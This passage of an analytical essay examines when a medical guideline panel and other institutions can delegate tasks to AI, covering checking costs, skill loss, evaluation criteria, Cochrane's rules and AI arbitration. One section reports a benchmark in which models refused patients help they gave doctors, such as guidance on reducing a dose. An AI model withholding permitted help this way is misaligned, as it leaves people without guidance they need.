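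Smith also gives a reason to keep human judgement, one that doesn't depend on such accidents. People who decide their own affairs can weigh how much they value taking part. An official decides for other people, who have a claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it. Here that claim belongs to the patients, so the panel isn't free to give up the ability to defend its recommendation just because its members find the work tedious.

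### Calculators

An obvious reply is that people have lost many skills to machines without regretting it. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and accountants who stopped adding up columns of figures had more time for other work.

This reply is right about calculators because they are very reliable. If a calculator made one error in ten million sums and each error caused a loss of 1,000 units, never checking it would lead to an average loss of 0.0001 units per sum. Its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the sum concerns money or drug doses, and updates don't change its arithmetic. People lose almost nothing by accepting its answers unchecked, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants lost a good deal by treating a chatbot the same way.

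The reply therefore applies to any function that a system performs about as dependably as a calculator does arithmetic. Formatting the guideline's references is probably one, and so is the arithmetic of pooling trials with an ordinary statistical program. If language models became that dependable at extracting numbers, the panel could let its members lose that skill too.

Shen and Tamkin use accounting software as an example of automation that let people move from calculation to better bookkeeping and tax strategies, but they add that people are still liable for errors and need the knowledge to find them. Kuhn and colleagues similarly see little harm in delegating routine work, but worry about delegating the thinking through which people come to understand a subject. Whether a task is routine can depend on who does it. Drafting a summary is routine for a doctor who has read hundreds of trials,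 but may be how a new panel member learns what to look for in one.

### Checks that need a different skill

Some checks don't require the skill needed to produce the result. Anyone who can read can compare an extracted number with the highlighted sentence it came from, and a diner who can't cook can tell that a soup is too salty. Falling out of practice at the task hardly affects people's ability to do such checks.

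Evidence from programming shows that the ability to find errors in code can depend on practice in writing it. In a quiz, the gap between programmers who had let AI write their code and those who hadn't was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions that only required reading code. The quiz tested people who were still learning, so an experienced programmer might keep the ability for longer.

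Finding what a system has missed usually takes the same skill as the original task. A doctor can reject a false alarm by looking at the place the software has marked, but has to search the whole bowel to find a growth the software missed. Similarly, a panel member who looks for relevant studies among the discarded abstracts is repeating the screening. The panel therefore shouldn't assume that someone who is good at rejecting the system's false alarms could also find what it missed.

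### Keeping up the practice

An organisation can also deliberately keep people in practice, as airlines do when they send experienced pilots back to the simulator. This would add fairly little to the panel's costs. With a system that is right 97% of the time and a good check, a delegated task costs 8, and a task done by a person costs 22 with the same check. If members do one task in ten by hand, the average cost rises to 9.4. That is still far below the 26 that a delegated task would cost if the panel's check caught only 20% of errors.

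Nobody knows whether doing one task in ten unaided is enough. The Polish doctors worked unaided in nearly half of their examinations and still found fewer adenomas, which suggests that practice alone may not keep people attentive. The Norwegian results are more hopeful, since the doctors' unaided performance was about the same after months with the software as before. Programmers who asked for explanations had better quiz scores, so some uses of AI may serve as practice, but confirming this would take a trial that randomly assigned people to those uses.

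Good intentions probably won't be enough, because a busy member will always have a sound reason to let the system do today's task. The panel has to schedule the practice and count it as work. It can also make members give reasons for accepting a number, which they otherwise never have to do. For example, the chair could pick one in 20 of the numbers a member accepted and ask her to explain why.

Members must do some of their practice starting from the question and the full trial reports. Smith warns that a system that prepares the record can determine, before anyone exercises judgement, which questions people consider, and that reviewing the results won't reveal this. If the system's summaries never mention how older patients responded, members who practise only on summaries won't learn to ask about it.

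The panel also has to find out whether the practice is working, and it will learn less about this from its ordinary work as the system improves. Among 1,000 extracted numbers, a system that is 97% accurate leaves 30 errors for members to catch, but one that is 99.9% accurate leaves only one. The panel can solve this problem by planting similar errors every year and comparing the results. Members should also do a few complete tasks without the system each year, since their accuracy shows how well the panel could cope if it had to stop using the system.

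These tests matter most when people leave. Suppose the panel has 12 members who each serve for six years, and two leave each year. The present members learned to judge trials before they had AI and may keep most of that ability. After six years, they will all have left. If their successors have only ever approved the system's work, the panel will have lost the skill without any member getting worse at it.

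A panel should therefore judge delegation over years as well as case by case. Before it hands over a function, it should ask who will be able to check the work in ten years and where they will have learned how. It may be enough for two or three members to regularly screen abstracts and analyse trials themselves, provided they have time to train others and at least one of them is new.

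## The criteria applied to real tasks

Before a panel delegates a function to AI, it has to decide what to find out about the task, the system and its own members. Four groups of researchers have proposed criteria that could help, each for assessing something different.

Tomašev and colleagues mainly assess the task. Of their eleven characteristics, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity matter most here. Their rule of "contract-first decomposition" is that people delegate a task only if they can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they split the task until they have a way to check each piece. For the panel, "draft the recommendation" fails this rule, but "extract the number of deaths from each trial" passes. Reversibility determines how much freedom a system should get. An agent can draft an email with little supervision, but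 sending it, deleting a database or making a financial trade calls for stricter limits.

Marchal and colleagues assess the AI agent by three criteria. It should be competent in its field, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. It should make falsifiable claims by setting out its evidence and what would overturn its conclusion. It should also be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions, as a good human inquirer would. Marchal and colleagues want public stakeholders to decide how much error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

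Karnatak and colleagues assess whether a particular user has good grounds for relying on a particular output. They set three conditions:

- **Humility:** the system makes its limits clear.
- **Access:** the user can inspect the evidence for the output and contest it.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system doesn't discount what some people know or need because of who they are.

In their view, all three are necessary, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another.

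Quattrociocchi and colleagues want tests of how a system arrives at its answers, in addition to scores for the answers. They ask for four kinds:

- whether the system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information or refuses to answer when it should;
- whether its conclusions follow causes or only correlations;
- whether it copes when familiar correlations break down;
- whether it withholds an answer when that is the correct response.

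The panel could test causal reasoning by rewriting a trial report so that patients choose whether to take the drug instead of being assigned at random, while the numbers of deaths stay the same. A system that reasons causally should become less confident that the drug prevented deaths, because healthier patients may have chosen it.

### Where the criteria disagree

All four groups want systems to signal when they may be wrong, and none accepts a good average score as enough. But their criteria can lead to opposite verdicts on the same task.

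Suppose a system extracts only 90% of the numbers correctly and presents them all with equal confidence, but highlights the sentence each number came from. Under Tomašev and colleagues' criteria, the panel could still delegate the extraction, because a member can check a number in seconds and correct the draft. The same system would fail on competence and humility under Marchal and colleagues' criteria, and under Karnatak and colleagues' criteria, easy access to the evidence wouldn't make up for the lack of humility. Delegating this task seems right only if somebody checks every number.

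Conversely, a system that looks safe can withhold guidance that patients need. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a set of 60 medical scenarios on which Gringras (2026) tested six models. In 22 of the scenarios, the same problem was presented once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The five models compared gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was only told to seek help elsewhere. Many of the scenarios described people who had already sought help elsewhere or couldn't.

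Such refusals may pass an ordinary safety test. In 73% of cases where a doctor rated a response as harmful because it withheld help, a language model used as a judge found no such harm. The system would fail Karnatak and colleagues' criteria because it treats people differently according to their status. The fourth test that Quattrociocchi and colleagues want wouldn't reveal the problem by itself, because it covers only cases where the system should withhold an answer, so a system that refused every request would pass.

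The sharpest disagreement concerns results that people can't yet check. Marchal and colleagues suggest that once agents surpass human expertise in a field, evaluators should look at the plausibility, testability and internal consistency of their reasoning instead of the accuracy of their output. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would see plausibility as the problem, since they fear that people accept plausible text as a substitute for evaluation. If a system produced an explanation in which the drug works through a mechanism nobody has described, the explanation's plausibility would be weak evidence for the panel. Testability is more useful, since the panel could ask researchers to run the test.

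### Eight questions

The panel can combine these criteria with the findings on thresholds, accountability, shared errors and skill to get eight questions, each with an answer that can be looked up or measured.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone measured accuracy on these cases? | Results for the narrowest group of cases that resembles the panel's own, broken down by the people affected |
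| Can people catch the errors at a bearable cost? | The share of planted errors that members catch, and the minutes each check takes |
| Does the system hand over when it should? | How often it declines planted cases that it can't answer, and how often it declines ones that it can |
| Who set the threshold? | The name of the body that chose it, and the cost ratio it chose |
| Who answers for the result? | The name of a person or body with the time, information and power to refuse |
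| Are the other checks independent? | How many planted errors every check missed |
| Will people keep the skill they need? | Yearly results for unaided work |
| Can the result be undone? | How long a correction takes, whom it has to reach, and what harm it can't repair |

Accuracy has to be measured separately for each affected group because a good average can hide unequal treatment. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) of three models that match résumés to job descriptions. When only the names on the résumés were changed, the models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of racial comparisons. For the panel, a screening system might fail similarly by missing trials from poorer countries more often than other trials.

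How often a system hands cases over also needs interpreting. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, which answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA-AI declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users thought it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to treat a refusal as information about the evidence. If a panel's system often declines, the panel should therefore first check whether the system lacks documents.

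The independence of a check is easy to overestimate. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real, and it said they were. Tomašev and colleagues mention a more elaborate check, in which several agents evaluate a result and those that agree with the majority get a reward. This might discourage careless or dishonest evaluations, but it doesn't help when most of the agents make the same mistake. It may even discourage an agent from reporting an error that the others missed.

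Good answers to some of these questions can make up for bad answers to others. In the earlier cost example, an AI system was right 90% of the time, a check caught 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error cost 1,000. The total cost was 22 per task. If the panel later notices half of the uncaught errors and corrects them at a cost of 100 each, the average uncaught error costs 550 and the total falls to 13. The system's accuracy could then drop to about 82% before the total returned to 22.

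No level of accuracy can settle who set the threshold or who answers for the result. It can't show that patients had a say in the cost ratio, or give a doctor someone to complain to. Karnatak and colleagues' claim that one condition can't replace another fits these two questions well. It fits humility less well, because a system that is almost never wrong has little need to signal doubt.

### What Cochrane and its partners allow

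Cochrane, an international organisation whose members write systematic reviews of medical research, already applies rules to many of the panel's tasks. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules it shares with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. People must oversee its use, and the authors remain accountable for the content and for the decision to use AI.

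Authors have to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, what numbers it reports or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar. They must also report their financial interests in the tool and explain why it suits the review. If they aren't sure, they may need to test it on part of the review first.

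The four organisations support the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. The RAISE guidance from March 2026, which Cochrane has partly reproduced, sorts uses of AI into five categories.

| Category | What reviewers may do with the output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, while accounting for known limitations and biases |
| Human verification required | Use it after careful checking, which typically means reading all of it |
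| Requires validation within the review | Use it if tests within the same review show that it performs well enough |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point or an addition to established methods |
| Not acceptable for use | Not rely on it |

The categories also determine how much authors have to report. According to Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, an acceptable use needs only a brief justification, but a use that requires human verification also needs a description of how the authors verified the output.

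The classification depends on both the task and the tool. Reviewers may use AI agents to explore the literature early on, but the guidance advises against using them in the formal search for evidence. A person must check any review questions a chatbot suggests, because the questions may be biased or repeat earlier reviews. Screening with AI must be validated within the review, according to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. The company sells a screening tool, and this is its own reading of the guidance.

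This approach covers accuracy, checking and accountability well. Flemyng and colleagues also tell reviewers to consider how much risk of error the review's users can tolerate, which is part of setting a threshold. The published rules put less emphasis on whether different checks share errors and whether future reviewers will be able to do the work unaided.

Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce errors by acting as a second reviewer. A single person who screens abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, so one panel member working alone would miss about 13 of the 100 relevant studies. The panel could add an AI system that misses 4 and discard an abstract only if both the member and the system reject it. If their errors were independent, the panel would lose about half a study on average. If the member missed all four studies that the system missed,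 the panel would lose 4. Both results are much better than losing 13, but the member would still have to read all 10,000 abstracts, so the system would replace only a second human reader.

The evidence behind such rules is still incomplete. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions to study in real reviews. It has said this isn't an endorsement, and planned to report results in the latter part of 2026. If those results are good, the verdicts on screening and extraction could soon become more permissive.

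### The guideline, function by function

The table below applies the eight questions to the panel's work. In the table, "a person" means a person or panel that can answer for the result.

| Function | Verdict | Condition or reason | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | To stay with a person | The system can suggest questions, but patients and doctors have to live with the choice | No accuracy result. The panel could adopt a standing rule, such as repeating a review after every large trial |
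| Searching | Delegable under conditions | An agent can explore the literature freely, but a librarian approves and records the formal search | An agent finds all planted studies on several topics, and other people can repeat its searches |
| Screening | Delegable under conditions | Members test the system on planted studies and sample its discards | It misses more planted studies than a pair of people would, or mostly misses one kind of trial |
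| Summarising and extracting | Delegable under conditions | A member compares each number with its source, and the patients in each summary with those in the trial | Accuracy above 99.75%, at which a check costs more than it saves in the earlier cost example |
| Proposing hypotheses | Delegable | Somebody tests a hypothesis before the panel relies on it | Members stop considering hypotheses that the system didn't list |
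| Inferring | Delegable under conditions | Software pools the trials, and a statistician decides which ones belong together | In blind tests, the system finds unsuitable trials as reliably as statisticians do |
| Estimating probability | Delegable under conditions | The panel compares the system's estimate with others, because AI forecasts of a policy's effects have a weak record | A good calibration record on the effects of treatments |
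| Checking | Delegable under conditions | The checking system comes from another company, and members test it with planted errors | It misses the same planted errors as the system it checks |
| Abstaining | Delegable under conditions | An ordinary program applies the panel's threshold and refers doubtful cases to a member | The system often gives numbers for planted reports that don't contain them |
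| Setting the acceptance threshold | To stay with a person | No test can show which cost ratio is right, and patients bear the cost of errors | No accuracy result |
| Accepting or asserting | To stay with a person | Doctors are owed reasons that the members can defend | For minor, easily reversed updates, a good record under a threshold that the panel fixed in advance |
| Certifying | To stay distributed | Readers rely on nobody having written, checked and approved the guideline alone | No accuracy result, because a perfect system would still need somebody to watch its operator |
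| Answering for and correcting the result | To stay with a person | The system can trace errors and draft replies, but it can't pay compensation or lose a position | New laws and institutions that could hold an AI system accountable |

Of the functions reserved for people, the verdict on accepting a claim is the hardest to justify reserving in every case. Suppose the guideline already recommends the drug for patients over 60, and a new trial moves the estimated probability of a net benefit from 96% to 95.8%, still above the panel's threshold of 90%. A program could update the figure overnight, and the panel would lose little by reviewing such changes once a month. If the probability fell below 90%, the program should trigger a panel meeting, because withdrawing the recommendation would affect thousands of patients and members might disagree about the evidence.

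One instruction to an agent can cover most of these rows, so the panel has to divide the instruction. Otherwise, the most permissive verdict will in effect apply to every function. The panel could, for example, let the agent search and screen but have it stop before pooling the trials so that the statistician can look at the list.

The agent may also pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility should then go back up the chain. If the panel hires one company's agent and that agent hires another company's, the first company answers to the panel for errors by either agent and can seek compensation from the second company. The panel then has to deal with only one company, but this helps only if the contract says so and the first company can check the second agent's work.

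### A proof and a published forecast

A mathematical proof with a Lean version does well on most of the eight questions. Lean doesn't share the model's errors, and an author can withdraw a faulty paper. Proving and checking the steps are therefore delegable, but a mathematician still has to check what was proved and whether it is new. Without a Lean version, the verdict becomes "delegable under conditions", because a specialist has to read the proof. If a large random sample of such proofs contained few errors, that would support relying on the rest before anyone had read them.

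Undoing a result in mathematics is harder than it looks. OpenAI could withdraw three of its manuscripts within a day because hardly anyone had used them. If 50 later papers had relied on the same construction, mathematicians would have had to work out which results in those papers still held.

Suppose a public health agency wants to publish an AI system's estimate that a flu outbreak has a 30% chance of filling a region's hospitals within two months. AI systems have good records on short-term questions in forecasting tournaments, but the agency would need a good record on outbreaks. It can let each institution choose its own threshold for acting, because a hospital may postpone operations at 20% while a school may close only at 60%.

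The agency has to answer for the number. Readers who see its name will assume that somebody checked what "filling" means and whether the system had simply repeated the price on a prediction market. The forecast may also change the outcome. If hospitals add beds because of it, they may never fill up, and the agency will struggle to tell whether the warning was useful or a false alarm. If hospitals postpone operations, revising the 30% the next morning won't undo the delay. The agency can therefore delegate the estimate under certain conditions, but it should keep the decision to publish. A long record of well-calibrated outbreak forecasts could justify automatic daily updates, provided an official could stop them.

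### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided from documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. According to the association, the system summarises the claims, lets the parties check that it has understood them, evaluates the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it and issues the final decision.

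Having the parties check the summary is a sensible safeguard, because each side knows its own argument better than any reviewer. A builder whose main point is that the owner approved the cheaper tiles will notice if the summary leaves that out. He can't check the evaluation in the same way, because he wants an award in his favour.

The accuracy of the award itself is difficult to measure. The association developed the system using past construction awards, so it can measure how often the system agrees with earlier arbitrators. But no later event shows who should have won a dispute about a leaking roof, and the earlier arbitrators may have shared a prejudice, for example in favour of large contractors.

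An arbitration award is even harder to undo, because American courts set awards aside for reasons such as fraud or evident bias, but normally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. A mistake that the human arbitrator misses will therefore usually stand. By the standard of Tomašev and colleagues, such a task needs close supervision, even if it concerns a few thousand dollars.

The human arbitrator's review is real only if it meets the conditions for a real signature. If a file runs to 300 pages and the fee covers two hours, an arbitrator who reads the draft first will probably look for support for its conclusion and leave most of the file unread. The association could test this with old cases by giving arbitrators some drafts in which the system had overlooked a decisive document and counting how often they found it. It could also have arbitrators write down a provisional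 view before they see the draft, although this would reduce the savings that attracted the parties.

The separation of roles is also weaker than in a court whose rulings can be appealed, because the same association provides the system, administers the case and offers the human arbitrator. That isn't improper, and ordinary arbitration has a similar structure, but an outside body should be able to examine a sample of drafts and final awards.

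Drafting the award can therefore be delegated under conditions, but a person should decide the case. The parties' consent could change this for small disputes. Two companies may reasonably prefer an automatic decision tomorrow to a human one in three months, since they bear the risk themselves. Either company should then have a short period to ask for a fresh decision by a person who hasn't seen the automatic one. This would make the result reversible, and the share of automatic decisions that people changed would show how much the parties were risking.

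### Who chooses the research questions

AI companies now use their own systems for much of their research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". In the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an independent count would be more convincing.

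These statements are compatible, since leading a project isn't the same as choosing which projects a company pursues. But agents can take over part of that choice without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose agents propose and rank 400 experiments a week, and the research leaders only have time to discuss the top 20. The leaders can truthfully say that they set the priorities, but the system has eliminated the other 380, as it did the panel's discarded abstracts.

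The leaders could reduce the gap by writing down their own priorities before they see the ranking, and by discussing ten randomly chosen proposals from the other 380 each week. If they think several of those ten belong in the top 20, the ranking is missing things they care about. If they never do, they have some reason to rely on the ranking, unless their own priorities have shifted to match it.

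It is hard to measure how accurately an AI system ranks proposed experiments because nobody runs most of the ones that are rejected. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two studies gave up on promising hypotheses too early, which is some evidence against letting agents decide what to abandon. A company could learn more by running 50 randomly chosen proposals that its system ranked low and comparing their results with those of 50 it ranked high.

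Even a good result from that test would show only that the system can predict which experiments will be informative. It wouldn't settle whether the company should study how to make models more capable or how to make them safer, or how much danger to outsiders is acceptable in an experiment. Some of the harm from those choices falls on people outside the company. And if every company relied on similar models to rank ideas, they might all neglect the same questions, as Kitcher's chemists neglected the less promising method.

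People can therefore delegate proposing questions to AI, and can delegate ranking them under certain conditions. People who can explain their choices should still set the priorities. If an experiment could endanger outsiders, they should share that decision so that someone who doesn't profit from the result can object before work begins. Once a company has published a dangerous method, cancelling the project won't remove the method from public knowledge.

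### When the system is more accurate than the person who answers

The hardest conflict arises when a person is accountable for a result that the system is more likely to get right. Suppose a panel member and a system both check 1,000 trial reports against the panel's entry requirements. The system is right 97% of the time and the member 90%, and their errors are independent.

| | Member right | Member wrong |
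|---|---|---|
| System right | 873 | 97 |
| System wrong | 27 | 3 |

There will be 100 errors if the member always follows her own judgement and 30 if she always defers to the system. They disagree on 124 reports, and the system is right about 97 of those (78%). So if she overrules it merely because she is the one who signs, she will usually make the result worse.

But she can examine the 124 disagreements more closely, perhaps by rereading the full reports or asking a colleague. If she then settles 90% of them correctly, about 15 errors will remain, half as many as if she always deferred. This is worth doing only if she settles more than 78% correctly, and the panel can find out whether she does by including some reports with known answers. She also has to record her own judgement before she sees the system's, or there may be few disagreements to examine.

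This works for entry requirements because somebody can eventually establish the right answer. The conflict is more serious if the system recommends a treatment for reasons that nobody on the panel can follow. Marchal and colleagues would have the system explain how it weighed the evidence, but they acknowledge that the reasoning current models display can be plausible without matching how they reached the answer. If the panel demands an explanation, it might therefore get something to repeat to doctors but not a real reason for the recommendation.

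A trial could supply one. Suppose the health service randomly assigns 100,000 consenting patients, half to the treatment the system recommends and half to the treatment the panel recommends. After a year, 1,000 patients in the system's group have died, compared with 1,200 in the panel's. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the panel kept its own recommendation because its members could explain it better, it would have to defend about 200 additional deaths for every 50,000 patients. That would be at least as hard as defending a decision to ignore the sealed box.

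The panel should adopt the system's recommendation in that case, and could still be accountable for the decision. Its members could explain how the trial worked, whom it included and why they consider fewer deaths more important than any additional side effects. They could not explain the biology, but doctors have long prescribed some effective drugs without knowing how they work. The trial would be evidence only for the version of the system and the population it tested.

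A trial of this kind doesn't satisfy everyone who is owed a reason. Suppose a bank's system gets 3% of lending decisions wrong and its staff get 10% wrong. An applicant refused because her file contains someone else's unpaid debt gains nothing from the lower error rate. She needs to know what the decision was based on and to reach someone who can change it. The bank can use the system and still give her both if it explains each refusal in terms she can check and has staff with enough time to reconsider contested cases. The bank would also learn from these appeals what kinds of error make up the 3%.

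For some tasks, nobody can show that the system is more accurate than a person. No trial could establish that an AI arbitrator decides disputes more justly than the person who signs the award, or that a model chooses better research priorities for society than people do. A company may believe this of its system, and may be right. But until there is an agreed way to measure it, the person accountable for the decision has no track record to justify deferring to the system, and should treat its output as an argument to consider.
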